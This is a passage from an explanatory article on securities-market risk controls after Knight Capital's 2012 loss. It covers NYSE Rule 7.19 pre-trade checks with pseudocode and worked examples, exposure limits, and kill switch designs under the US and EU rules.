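The detail in the European rules would have made clear to Knight's staff that they needed automatic alerts and someone to approve substantial software changes. But a firm may treat a long list of requirements as complete. The SEC avoided prescribing one set of controls for every firm and told brokers to regard its requirements as a minimum.

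A European firm in Knight's position would have needed a named person to approve the SMARS update, but that person could have approved sound code without learning that a technician had missed one of the eight servers.

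## The checks a computer makes before an order leaves

The Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that are too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated, but it doesn't set numerical limits. Rule 7.19 of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lists more concrete checks, and the exchange publishes an explanation of how each one works.

The NYSE runs these checks on its own computers when an order arrives. Member firms choose whether to set most of the limits, and the NYSE (2025) warns in its technical specification that using them does not by itself satisfy the Market Access Rule. A broker still needs checks in its own systems, which can add up its orders across all venues.

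The first three limits date from the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend its Rules* (2020). Cboe's exchanges had adopted similar limits in 2017 and Nasdaq in 2018. The NYSE has since extended its list three times:

| Date of the SEC's order or notice | Limits added to Rule 7.19 |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2020 | Shares per order, notional value per order, gross exposure |
| 1 March 2023 | Price, order type, restricted stocks, duplicate orders, size against average daily volume |
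| 5 March 2024 | Separate gross limits for open orders and for completed trades |
| 6 June 2024 | Rate of orders |

Each check uses different information:

| Check | Input | The order fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum shares | Number of shares | The number exceeds the limit |
| Maximum notional value | Price times shares | The value exceeds the limit |
| Share of average daily volume | Number of shares, and the stock's average volume over 20 trading days | The order exceeds a set percentage of that average |
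| Price collar | The order's price and the best bid or offer | A buyer bids too far above the best offer, or a seller asks too far below the best bid |
| Restrictions | The stock, the order type, and whether it is a short sale | The firm has barred that stock or kind of order |
| Duplicate orders | Recent orders for the same stock, price and size | Too many identical orders arrive in a row |
| Order rate | Number of recent orders | The count has already reached the limit |
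| Gross exposure | Value of the day's open orders and trades | The total exceeds the limit |

The NYSE rejects an order that fails any of the first seven checks. Each firm chooses in advance whether a breach of its gross exposure limit only triggers a warning or also blocks its new orders.

### Size and price

A firm that limits both the number of shares and the notional value of an order catches mistakes that either limit alone would miss. A limit of 5,000 shares by itself allows a $3 million order in a $600 stock, and a limit of $150,000 by itself allows an order for 150,000 shares of a $1 stock.

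The volume check adjusts for how much a stock normally trades. An order for 5,000 shares is tiny in a stock that trades ten million shares a day, but it is half a day's trading in one that averages 10,000. Firms set the limit as a percentage of average volume, either for each of four volume bands or for a single stock. They can also switch the check off for stocks below a minimum average volume, which exempts the stocks whose prices a large order moves most.

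The price collar is the only one of the eight checks with a compulsory limit. The NYSE allows a gap of 10 percent for stocks priced at $25 or less, 5 percent for those up to $50 and 3 percent above that, or 15 cents if that is more. If the best offer is $20.02, the exchange rejects a buy order with a limit price (the most the buyer will pay) of $22.02 or higher. Firms can tighten the collar, but they cannot loosen it for most orders during regular hours.

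The restrictions depend on how the firm labels its order. A firm can tell the NYSE to reject all its short sales in a stock, but a short sale marked as an ordinary sale will still get through.

### Repetition and rate

The NYSE finds duplicates by comparing each buy order with the previous buy order from the same firm on the same connection, and it does the same for sell orders. If the stock, price and number of shares all match, the exchange adds one to its count of identical orders. Otherwise, the count goes back to one. With a limit of three, the exchange accepts three identical orders in a row and rejects the fourth. The firm also chooses a time window of between half a second and ten seconds.

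This method misses a faulty program that alternates between two stocks. Each order differs from the one before, so the program never reaches the limit, however many orders it sends.

The rate limit covers that case because it counts orders in all stocks together, along with changes to existing orders. Several market participants had asked for it, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2024). The NYSE counts the orders it rejects as well as those it accepts, so a program that keeps sending orders at full speed stays blocked. If the program slows down enough, the exchange accepts its orders again without anyone's approval.

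### Total exposure

The last check adds up everything a firm has done that day:

```
gross exposure =
    sum over open orders of (price x shares not yet traded)
  + sum over the day's trades of (price x shares traded)
```

Gross exposure counts both purchases and sales as positive amounts. A firm that buys 100 shares at $20 and sells them at $20 holds no position, but its gross exposure is $4,000. Placing an order for another 100 shares at $20 raises the figure to $6,000 before the order trades.

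The NYSE originally offered only a limit on this combined total. In March 2024 it added separate limits for open orders and completed trades, as described in another SEC notice, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2024). A market maker with many open orders, few of which trade, can now set a high limit on open orders and a much lower one on completed trades.

The exchange keeps this running total in a separate process, outside the path that orders follow, so one or more orders can trade before a block takes effect. The NYSE suggests using the limits on single orders to restrict how far these trades can exceed the total limit. It also calculates the total separately for each of its five stock exchanges, so a firm with a $2 million limit on each can reach $10 million across the group.

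### One order through the sequence

A broker can run the checks in a sequence like this simplified one:

```
when a new order arrives:
    value = order.price * order.shares

    if order.stock is restricted:                      reject
    if order.shares > max_shares:                      reject
    if value > max_value:                              reject
    if order.shares > max_percent * average_volume:    reject
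    if order.price is outside the collar:              reject
    if identical_orders_in_a_row >= max_identical:     reject
    if orders_in_last_second >= max_rate:              reject
    if open_value + traded_value + value > max_gross:  reject

    open_value = open_value + value
    send the order
```

Suppose a customer wants to buy 3,000 shares at no more than $20.05 each. The best offer is $20.02, and the stock trades 400,000 shares on an average day. The customer already has $300,000 of open orders and has traded $1,650,000 that day. The limits below are invented.

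| Check | This order | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted stock | Not on the list | | Pass |
| Shares | 3,000 | 5,000 | Pass |
| Notional value | $60,150 | $150,000 | Pass |
| Share of average daily volume | 0.75 percent | 2 percent | Pass |
| Price | $20.05 | Below $22.02 | Pass |
| Identical orders in a row | First | 3 | Pass |
| Orders in the last second | 41st | 100 | Pass |
| Gross exposure | $2,010,150 | $2,000,000 | Reject |

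The order is acceptable on its own but fails because of the customer's earlier trading. An order for 2,000 shares would have passed, with a total of $1,990,100.

The second-to-last line of the pseudocode adds an accepted order to the total before the order goes out. Without that line, two orders for 2,000 shares could arrive together and each pass when checked against the old total of $1,950,000, bringing the customer's total to $2,030,200. A broker that sends orders from several servers has to share one total among them or give each server part of the limit.

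### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until a person releases it. Soft blocks suit orders that are unusual but may be correct. For example, if a customer who normally buys $50,000 of stock at a time sends an order for $400,000, a trader can call to ask whether it is a mistake.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, lists common failings and good practice in its *Market Access Rule*. For soft blocks, it recommends written steps for deciding what to do with a held order and a recorded reason for every release. A supervisor should review those reasons separately, and the firm should use the results when judging how well its controls work. FINRA recommends hard blocks for bond orders that would breach a threshold.

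A soft block depends on the person releasing the orders, and someone who has released fifty harmless orders in a morning may not read the next one carefully. Against a runaway program, a soft block can still work as well as a hard one. If a program sends 1,500 orders in a second and a trader needs ten seconds to review each, reviewing them all takes more than four hours. The orders do no harm while they wait, but this protection is lost if the software lets the trader release them all at once.

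### Who sets a limit and who may raise it

Comparing an order's value with a limit takes about two lines of code, but managing the limit is harder. In *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls*, Shen (2021) uses an invented limit of $128 million per order to ask who chose the figure, who approved it, where the firm recorded the reason and who can overwrite it. Someone also has to decide what happens when a customer has a good reason to exceed the limit.

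On the NYSE, the firm that sends the orders sets its own limits. It can also let its clearing firm, which is responsible for settling its trades, set limits on shares, notional value and gross exposure. If the two firms set different limits, the lower one applies. In an SEC example, a trading firm allows orders of up to $20 million and its clearing firm allows up to $15 million, so the exchange would stop an order above $15 million.

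A firm can also set limits for each trading desk as well as for the whole firm. Suppose it sets a gross exposure limit of $500 million for the firm and the same limit for each of three desks. If two desks reach $250 million each, the firm has reached its limit, and a block applies to all three desks even though none has reached its own. For the price collar, however, the desk's setting overrides the firm's, so a desk with a 2 percent collar keeps it even if the firm has chosen 1 percent.

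Firms can change their limits on the NYSE during the day, and the changes remain in force the next morning, so a temporary increase lasts until someone reverses it. FINRA found that some firms raised credit and capital thresholds without prior approval, did not record why, or did not make sure that temporary increases ended.

A firm can avoid relying on anyone's memory by giving each increase an end time:

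```
if now < end_time: limit = raised_limit
otherwise:         limit = normal_limit
```

A customer with a $2 million limit may need $10 million on the day a stock index changes its members. A risk manager approves the higher limit until 4 p.m., when the system restores the old one. If the limit stayed at $10 million, a faulty program at that customer a month later could trade five times as much before the broker's systems stopped it. FINRA recommends testing that the limit resets automatically.

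### Choosing the numbers

A limit on order value has to be low enough to stop mistaken orders without stopping too many correct ones. Suppose a trading desk sends 10,000 correct orders a day, the largest worth $600,000. A $100,000 limit would stop 500 of them, a $250,000 limit would stop 20, and a $600,000 limit would stop none.

| Limit per order | Good orders stopped per day | Largest mistaken order that passes |
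|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 500 | $100,000 |
| $250,000 | 20 | $250,000 |
| $600,000 | 0 | $600,000 |
| $50 million | 0 | $50 million |

The choice is between a limit of $250,000 and one of $600,000, because raising the limit from $600,000 to $50 million would let through no more good orders but would allow an error 83 times as large. The desk could use both, with a soft block at $250,000, which would give someone 20 orders a day to review, and a hard block at $600,000.

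Past orders are an imperfect guide because the desk's largest order next month may be bigger. Shen suggests watching the rejection rate. The firm should consider raising a limit if it has stopped many orders for several quarters because customers are trading in larger amounts, and lowering it if the largest order has been only 30 percent of the limit. With Shen's $128 million limit, that largest order would be $38.4 million, and a mistaken order three times as big would pass.

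Limits also need to vary with the stock. FINRA criticised firms for ignoring how many shares were available to trade and how quickly new orders replaced those that had traded. It also objected to price controls that exempted whole order types, such as orders for the closing auction. A firm may have a practical reason for an exemption, such as the lack of a good reference price, but a faulty program can send exempt orders as easily as any others.

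A limit can be set so high that it never stops an order. The NYSE, for example, accepts a volume percentage of up to 999,999,999, which no real order will reach. Its system treats a limit of zero as the strictest setting and a blank field as no limit, so someone who deletes a figure to stop a desk from trading would instead remove the limit.

### What the checks cost in time

Firms once sought naked access partly because a broker's checks slowed their orders. An exchange's own checks now add very little delay. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2023), the NYSE expected its 2020 and 2023 checks together to add "significantly less than one microsecond" (a millionth of a second). This figure is an expectation, not a published measurement, and it excludes the broker's own checks.

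Even if each check took a full microsecond, checking 1,500 orders one after another would take only 1.5 milliseconds, so a computer could easily have kept up with SMARS. Firms object to the delay because they race each other for the same price, and even a tiny difference in speed can matter.

The NYSE therefore sends every order through the checks, including orders from firms that set no limits. In 2021 Citadel Securities, a large market maker, had urged exchanges to treat all orders alike, arguing that if checks slowed only the firms that used them, every firm would have a reason to avoid them. That incentive had already proved strong when brokers competed over naked access.

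Hyannis Port Research, which sells risk controls to brokers, complained that the NYSE's approach was a "latency tax" on customers who bought their checks elsewhere. It argued that firms already subject to the delay would be more likely to use the exchange's tools than a competitor's. The NYSE, which also had a commercial interest, replied that the delay was too small to affect that choice and that outside products, unlike its own, could track a firm's risk across all markets.

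### Knight's orders against each check

The NYSE's version of these checks did not exist on 1 August 2012. The replay below asks whether each kind of check would have worked at the point where orders left SMARS. It rests on four assumptions:

- Trading ran at an even pace, which gives about 1,500 executions and $2.5 million of new positions a second.
- A typical child order was for about 100 shares, the average size of an execution. The SEC did not publish order sizes.
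- Each child order led to about one execution.
- Knight mostly traded in one direction in each stock. Dividing its $6.65 billion gross position by 397 million shares then gives an average price of about $17.

| Check | What it would have measured | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum shares | About 100 shares | Pass |
| Maximum notional value | About $1,700 | Pass |
| Share of average daily volume | 1 percent or less, even in a stock that trades only 10,000 shares a day | Pass |
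| Price collar | A price close to the current quote | Mostly pass |
| Restrictions | Ordinary listed stocks, with short sales marked as ordinary sales | Pass |
| Duplicate orders | Similar orders mixed across 154 stocks | Depends on the design |
| Order rate | About 1,500 orders a second | Stop, with a limit suited to SMARS |
| Gross exposure | Growth of $2.5 million a second | Stop, at a time that depends on the limit |
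| Comparison with the parent order | More shares than the customer had ordered | Stop at the first excess order |

#### Price

A price collar that follows the current quote does little to stop a program stuck in a buying loop, because the purchases push up the quote and the highest permitted price rises with it. The exchanges' price bands have the same weakness.

Knight's own 9.5 percent cap did not have this weakness because it stayed fixed to an earlier quote, but it exempted the 212 parent orders because they had arrived before the open for the opening auction. The SEC did not explain the exemption. Quotes before the open can be sparse and far apart, which makes them a poor reference. The NYSE now also exempts certain opening auction orders from its collar.

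If the cap had applied, it would probably have affected only a minority of the 154 stocks, since the SEC counted just 37 whose prices moved more than ten percent while Knight did most of the trading.

FINRA now recommends measuring the combined price effect of child orders over a short period, starting from the quote when the first one goes out. A 3 percent limit on that effect would probably have stopped the loop in at least the 75 stocks where the SEC found that Knight had contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent, but only after their prices had moved.

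#### Duplicates and rate

The NYSE's duplicate check might have missed most of Knight's orders. SMARS was working on parent orders in many stocks at once, so successive orders were probably for different stocks, and each change of stock would have reset the count. A check that counted separately for each stock would have caught more of them, because Knight averaged about ten executions a second in each stock.

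A strict limit on the number of orders in each stock would also stop a router that is working correctly. A router that splits an order for 50,000 shares into pieces of 100 sends 500 similar orders.

The loop's order rate was easier to tell apart from normal business. SMARS accounted for one percent or more of US share trading, and one percent of the 22.1 million daily trades in NYSE-listed stocks in October 2009 is about nine a second. This is only a rough guide to its normal rate, which would have been higher at the open, but a limit of 100 orders a second would have allowed about ten times that estimate. At its average pace, the loop would have reached the limit in less than a tenth of a second.

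The result then depends on whether rejected orders count toward the limit. If they do, as on the NYSE, the loop stays blocked for as long as it keeps sending at that speed. If only accepted orders count, the check slows the loop to 100 orders a second. Over 45 minutes that would still mean 270,000 executions and, if the position and loss shrank in proportion, a position of about $450 million and a loss of about $31 million. A router with several connections to an exchange could trade faster if each connection had its own count. FINRA has criticised firms that do not add up messages across connections and venues.

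#### Gross exposure

Knight already had a suitable figure in the $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but it had no automatic link to its orders. The time at which a linked limit would have stopped SMARS depends on its size. The estimates count only the unwanted positions and spread the loss evenly over them:

| Limit | Time to reach it | Approximate loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
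| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| $5 billion | 34 minutes | $350 million |

With a $2 million limit, SMARS would have made about 1,200 unwanted trades instead of four million. Trading was slower in the first minute, so the limit would probably have taken several seconds to trigger, without changing the loss much.

A $2 million limit makes sense for an account that should hold very little, but it would have been far too low for Knight as a whole, which handled about a tenth of US share trading and needed to place billions of dollars of orders a day. The failure also began when the market opened, when Knight would have used almost none of a firm-wide daily limit. That limit alone could have let the loop run for many minutes, so Knight also needed smaller limits for SMARS and the 33 Account.

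#### Orders in and orders out

The SEC gave one example of the control that SMARS lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a control could work like this:

```
committed = shares already bought + shares in open child orders
if committed + child.shares > parent.shares: reject the child order
```

The same test works for a sale. For a parent order of 500 shares and child orders of 100, the check accepts five child orders and rejects the sixth. With this check, customers would have received their shares and Knight would have traded nothing extra. The check must keep its own count, because Power Peg's broken count would always have shown zero shares bought.

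This check needs no calibration because the size of the customer's own order is the limit. It works for a parent order of 100 shares or 100,000, and it stops a slow loop as reliably as one that sends 1,500 orders a second.

Comparing a router's fills with the parent order cannot catch a mistake in the parent order itself. If a customer types 50,000 shares instead of 500, the router can fill all 50,000 and the fills will match the order. The comparison would not have prevented Knight's loss in October 2011 either, because the market-making desk was producing its own quotes from old test data and had no customer order to compare them with. A price collar might have caught those quotes if they were far enough from the market, and a limit on gross exposure could have capped the loss.

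## Kill switches: how a firm's trading is cut off

About eight weeks after Knight's loss, US exchanges and a group of large trading firms proposed a second safeguard, on the exchanges' own computers. Each exchange would measure the positions a member firm had built up that day and disconnect the firm if they passed a preset limit. The industry calls such a control a kill switch, meaning a command or automatic trigger that stops a firm's new orders and may cancel its open ones.

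The Industry Working Group described the plan in its 28 September 2012 letter to the SEC. It wanted the switch to catch failures that a broker's own controls had missed, not to replace the Market Access Rule. Because the switch would count completed trades, some unwanted trades would always go through before it acted.

### Peak Net Notional Exposure

The group called its measure Peak Net Notional Exposure. For each stock, the exchange subtracts the shares a firm has sold from those it has bought and multiplies the difference by the price. It then adds up the results for all stocks, ignoring any minus signs:

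```
exposure = sum over all stocks of |shares bought - shares sold| x price
```

In the letter's example, a firm buys 100 shares of XYZ at $10 and sells 40 of them, so it is long 60 shares worth $600. It also sells short 100 shares of ABC at $5 and buys back 20, so it is short 80 shares worth $400. Its exposure is $600 + $400 = $1,000.

Sales offset purchases only within the same stock, because a firm that is long XYZ and short ABC can lose on both.

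Under the group's formula, the final positions that the SEC reported for Knight total $6.65 billion. If long and short positions in different stocks could cancel out, the total would be $350 million. A $1 billion limit would have stopped Knight under the group's formula, but with such netting its final positions would have been within the limit.

The measure suits market makers. One that buys $50 million of a stock during the day and sells the same amount has almost no exposure by this formula, though it has traded $100 million, so its limit can be much closer to the positions it normally holds. But a faulty program can lose money without building up a position. If it keeps buying at $20.02 and selling at $20.00, it loses two cents a share for as long as it runs, and its exposure stays near zero. The group was also considering triggers based on trading volume and on the value of open orders,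 which might catch such a program, but it left them for later study.

The group wrote that preliminary data suggested the limit would have helped in recent incidents. It did not include the data in the letter.

### From the first warning to the restart

The group proposed making the switch mandatory for every broker on an exchange. It would work in five steps:

1. The broker and the exchange agree on limits, either for a single connection or for several together.
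2. The exchange sends an automatic alert when the firm reaches a set percentage of its limit.
3. The firm finds out why its exposure is so high and raises the limit if it has a good reason.
4. If the firm passes the limit, the exchange shuts down its trading session.
5. The exchange reopens the session only after an authorised person at the firm confirms verbally that it can restart, and the exchange accepts this.

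The third step depends on the firm's judgment. On 1 August Knight's staff could see positions piling up in the 33 Account but could not tell where they came from. Staff in that situation have no good reason to raise a limit, although someone who assumed the positions were customers' business might do it anyway. The proposal improves on that morning's telephone calls because the exchange disconnects the firm if nobody there acts.

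The group also suggested adjusting the limits to reflect overall market volume, because a fixed limit is more likely to stop normal trading on a busy day.

### What a single exchange can see

Each exchange would watch only the trades on its own market, so none would have seen Knight's full position.

The table below uses invented limits to show how much this matters. It assumes that Knight's position grew evenly to $6.65 billion and that its trades were split equally among five exchanges.

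| Limit | One control sees every trade | Each exchange sees a fifth | Knight's total position when the five exchanges act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Stops after 41 seconds | Stops after 3.4 minutes | $500 million |
| $500 million | Stops after 3.4 minutes | Stops after 17 minutes | $2.5 billion |
| $1 billion | Stops after 6.8 minutes | Stops after 34 minutes | $5 billion |
| $2 billion | Stops after 14 minutes | Never stops | $6.65 billion |

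A firm could set its limit on each exchange at a fifth of its total, but then a busy day on one exchange could get the firm disconnected there while its total position was still acceptable. An exchange can also overestimate a firm's risk. If a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $20 on one exchange and sells them on another, it has no net position, yet each exchange records an exposure of $20,000.

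Disconnecting a faulty router from one exchange would not necessarily stop it, because the router may send its next orders to another market. The group suggested that an exchange could confidentially tell the others when it halted a firm, but said this needed more thought because not every firm belongs to every exchange.

For the longer term, the group wanted to study a single control at the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), whose subsidiaries clear trades from all US stock markets. The DTCC did not yet have the data for this because some firms offset their trades against each other and reported only the result, late in the day. One of its subsidiaries had asked the SEC in 2006 to approve a rule requiring firms to report trades almost immediately, but the SEC was still reviewing the request six years later.

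### The roundtable of 2 October 2012

The SEC (2012) had already arranged a public discussion of trading technology for 2 October, with one panel on preventing errors and another on responding to them. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, everyone on the second panel supported kill switches but could not agree on a design.

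Much of the disagreement was about switches that might be triggered too easily. Anna Ewing, the chief information officer of Nasdaq's parent company, warned against treating a kill switch as "the big red easy button", BusinessTech reported. Panellists wanted several thresholds and time to explain themselves before an exchange disconnected them. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better, since a complicated switch adds more software that can fail.

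At Knight's average rate of loss, delaying the cutoff for a five-minute telephone call to explain the problem would have cost roughly $51 million. Several thresholds are useful if the first is low enough for the firm to investigate while its positions are still small, but a delay after the last one is reached would mostly give the faulty program more time to trade.

Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade thought that an exchange or market maker that cut off his firm automatically would destabilise the market it was trying to protect. According to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable*, he also argued that an automatic switch could do more harm than a manual one because its software could malfunction.

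He had a point about false alarms, since disconnecting a large broker also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. But Knight's 45-minute delay is evidence against relying on people alone. Dave Lauer, the former high-speed trader who had been surprised by that delay, spoke on the other panel. He later argued in WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* that computers should monitor such complex systems because people cannot.

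One participant called the decision to stop processing orders a "commercial" one for each firm. Schapiro disagreed, saying the decision also affected market integrity and confidence in the market.

Jamil Nazarali of the trading firm Citadel wanted each firm to have a manual kill switch on an independent connection to the exchange. The connection should be independent because the system a firm normally uses to cancel its orders may be the one that has broken. Markets Media reported him as saying that Knight either had no kill switch or had one that failed.

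GETCO (2012), the trading firm that later merged with Knight, supported exchange kill switches in a letter to the SEC and asked for two simpler tools to be more widely available:

- **Cancel on disconnect.** If a firm's connection to an exchange drops, the exchange cancels its waiting orders. Without this, a technician can unplug a faulty server and leave orders on the exchange that can still trade.
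- **Drop copies.** The exchange sends a second report of each trade over a separate connection, so the firm can check its positions against an independent record. Knight's own risk screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

#### Hedged positions

A limit on exposure can also interrupt a firm halfway through reducing its risk. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of a stock index fund and starts to hedge by selling short $10 million of the shares in the index. Each side should gain roughly what the other loses. Peak Net Notional Exposure adds the two sides together, so it rises even as the hedge reduces the firm's risk.

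If the limit is $15 million, the exchange disconnects the firm after it has sold $5 million of the shares. The other $5 million of the fund is unhedged, so a 2 percent fall in the market costs the firm about $100,000. A firm with this strategy needs a limit of more than $20 million, which would also let a faulty program build up $20 million of unhedged positions.

### From Nasdaq's halt to Nasdaq's switch

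The four largest US exchange companies said in late September 2012 that they were ready to build kill switches. In December, Flanagan (2012) reported in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* that exchanges in the United States and Europe were beginning to install safeguards.

On 22 August 2013, a technical failure interrupted trading in all Nasdaq-listed stocks. SEC chair Mary Jo White called in the leaders of the exchanges on 12 September. The SEC (2013) published a list of what they had to do, including rule changes for kill switches that would let exchanges "shut down trading in the event of technological failures".

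A switch that disconnects one broker would not have prevented the Nasdaq interruption, which began in the market's own systems. In Markets Media's *Kill Switches Stir Controversy*, John Edge of NICE Actimize, which sells risk and surveillance systems, said that other brokers can take over a failed broker's customer orders, but an exchange's failure can affect everyone. He thought exchanges needed a "fail-over switch" to move the matching of buyers and sellers to a working system. The rest of White's list addressed the August failure more directly, since it covered the central price networks and the procedures for halting and reopening trading.

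The exchanges replied jointly in November, in FINRA's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure*. After a year of trying, the stock exchanges still had not agreed on a common kill switch. The options exchanges already had their own switches and agreed to improve them.

Nasdaq filed its own kill switch rule in February 2014, and the switch was due to start on 1 March. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2014), a firm could set a limit on its net exposure from completed trades for each identifier it traded under. Nasdaq would e-mail the firm at 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 percent of the limit. Once the firm passed the limit, Nasdaq would disable its connections and cancel its open orders.

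To start trading again, the firm had to contact Nasdaq's staff and explain why the switch had tripped and why it was safe to reconnect. This was stricter than the working group's plan, which required only a confirmation. The rule was weaker in other ways. The switch was free but optional, and a firm whose trading desks shared one identifier could not set separate limits for them.

The switch also did not cancel orders for the opening auction in the two minutes before it, or orders for the closing auction in the ten minutes before it, because Nasdaq's rules prohibited cancellation then. Those orders could still trade in the auction, and Nasdaq would then cancel whatever remained.

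The five warnings come closer together as a firm nears its limit. If Knight had set a $500 million limit and a fifth of its trades had been on Nasdaq, the first warning would have come after about eight and a half minutes and the last about 50 seconds before the cut-off.

### The NYSE's switch under Rule 7.19

When an order breaks one of Rule 7.19's limits on single orders, the NYSE rejects it and the firm can keep trading. If the firm breaches a limit on its total exposure, it can be cut off altogether.

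#### What happens at the limit

Whoever sets an exposure limit must also choose what the NYSE does when the firm exceeds it. The text of the rule in NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* gives three options:

| Setting | New orders | Orders already waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Notification only | Accepted | Stay on the exchange |
| Block only | Rejected | Stay until they trade or the firm cancels them |
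| Cancel and block | Rejected | Cancelled, except orders meant only for an auction |

With notification only, everything depends on someone reading the message and acting on it, which nobody did with Knight's 97 e-mails.

The "block only" option stops a runaway program from sending more orders to the NYSE, but the firm's position can still grow as its waiting orders trade. If the firm has $30 million of buy orders waiting, it may end up owning $30 million more stock after the block. The "cancel and block" option removes that risk for all waiting orders except the auction orders. The choice between the two would probably have made little difference for Knight, because so many of its child orders traded quickly.

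According to the SEC, a firm can choose a different response for each of its limits on open orders and completed trades. For example, it might choose to be notified when its open orders are unusually large, but use "cancel and block" when its completed trades are unusually large.

#### Who can pull the switch

A firm can tell the NYSE at any time, even before it reaches a limit, to block its new orders, cancel its auction orders, cancel all its other waiting orders, or do any combination of these. The command can cover the whole firm or a single desk.

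The clearing firm can give the same command if the trading firm has authorised it. Each firm that sets an exposure limit also chooses how the exchange responds when exposure reaches it. Suppose the trading firm sets a limit of $500 million with "block only", and the clearing firm sets $400 million with "cancel and block". The NYSE acts at $400 million and follows the clearing firm's choice. If both had set $400 million, the exchange would apply the stricter response.

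The clearing firm has good reason to want this power, since it may have to pay if the trading firm cannot. But it needs the trading firm's permission. Under a similar arrangement on Nasdaq, a trading firm can at any time take back the control it has given its clearing firm, according to a filing by Nasdaq (2025).

#### Whose consent restores trading

After an automatic block, the NYSE will not let the firm enter new orders until the firm consents. If the firm has chosen to require its clearing firm's consent as well, the NYSE needs both.

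The working group's plan had also given the exchange a say in restarting trading, and Nasdaq's 2014 rule required an explanation. Rule 7.19 requires neither. This gives the firm more control over a false alarm, but it also lets someone who wrongly believes the fault is fixed restart the faulty program. Knight's technicians made that kind of mistake when they removed good code from seven servers.

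| | Working group's plan, 2012 | Nasdaq's rule, 2014 | NYSE Rule 7.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by firms | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| What it measures | Net position in each stock, added up | Net exposure from completed trades | Gross value of open orders, completed trades or both |
| At the limit | Exchange shuts the session | Exchange blocks new orders and cancels open ones | Depends on the setting |
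| Restart | Authorised person confirms and exchange accepts | Firm explains the cause and why it is safe | Firm consents, and its clearing firm if the firm requires it |

Blocking a firm can disrupt trading for others, the kind of side effect that worried Steinberg. On the NYSE, for example, a designated market maker is a firm with special duties in particular stocks, including running their auctions. After a block, it cannot run an auction that includes its own orders until the exchange reinstates it.

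#### Why the switch is optional

The NYSE does not require firms to use these tools, and an optional switch would probably not have helped Knight, whose managers believed their existing controls complied with the Market Access Rule. Even a mandatory switch would help only if someone checked the limits, because a firm could set its limit too high to ever trigger the switch.

The NYSE's tools do not satisfy the Market Access Rule by themselves, partly because the exchange sees only some of a broker's orders. The rule also requires a broker's systems to reject orders that exceed a credit or capital threshold, but the tools' notification-only setting lets those orders through. In addition, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of its checks, while Rule 7.19 allows a clearing firm to set limits for the broker.

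### The kill function in European law

The European Union requires trading firms to have their own kill switch. Under Article 12 (*Kill functionality*) of its 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in an emergency, on any or all of the venues it trades on, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

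ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, stated in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine switches and written procedures instead of connecting all its systems to one button. A single decision must still be able to immediately withdraw all of the firm's orders or any subset of them. Where a firm does have one master button, ESMA recommended gradual procedures, because withdrawing every order at once could disrupt the market.

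The same article requires a firm to know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent. If Knight's staff had been able to see that every unexplained trade in the 33 Account came from SMARS, they could have disconnected the router and left the rest of the firm running.

Article 12 requires only the ability to cancel waiting orders. Cancellation alone would have done little to stop Power Peg, which kept sending new orders. A firm also has to stop the program, or block its orders with the pre-trade checks that the regulation requires separately.

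Firms that let clients trade under their identifier must also monitor those clients' orders and be able to block or cancel some of them automatically, under Article 21 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016).

European trading venues also need a kill switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders when the member asks because a technical fault prevents it from doing so itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. The first case is close to what Nazarali had asked for in 2012.

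US rules leave more to the firm than European rules do. The Market Access Rule's general duty covers guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, but the rule does not describe a kill function. European firms must have one, though they still have to decide when to use it.

### A command, a trigger or a halt

People use "kill switch" for at least three different designs:

| | A person's command | An automatic trigger | A halt of the whole market |
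|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | Someone at the firm or its clearing firm | A preset limit | The exchange or a market-wide rule |
| Whose trading stops | One firm's, or one desk's | One firm's, or one desk's | Everyone's |
| Main strength | Can respond to problems nobody foresaw | Works in less than a second and needs no approval | Works when the market's own systems have failed |
| Main weakness | Depends on someone deciding in time | Misses faults that stay under the limit | Stops firms that have done nothing wrong |

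A kill switch command needs someone with the authority to give it and a connection that still works. Nasdaq's options exchange ISE has planned a manual switch on a separate screen that does not depend on the firm's own systems, according to FinanceFeeds' *Nasdaq ISE plans to expand Kill Switch risk protection*. Knight's staff might have benefited from such a screen, but they would also have needed permission to use it.

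An automatic trigger, which cuts off trading without anyone's approval, can be placed at the trading firm or at the exchange. Citadel argued that trading platforms are in the best position to monitor many firms consistently, according to Markets Media's *Futures Industry Responds CFTC Concept Release*. That argument is more convincing for futures than for shares, which trade on many venues, so a firm like Knight needs its main trigger inside the firm, with the exchanges' triggers as a backstop.

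A market-wide halt was unnecessary because other brokers were working normally. It would have stopped Knight, but also every other investor who wanted to trade that morning. Halts triggered by sharp price moves had not stopped trading in most of the stocks Knight was buying and selling.

### The positions that remain

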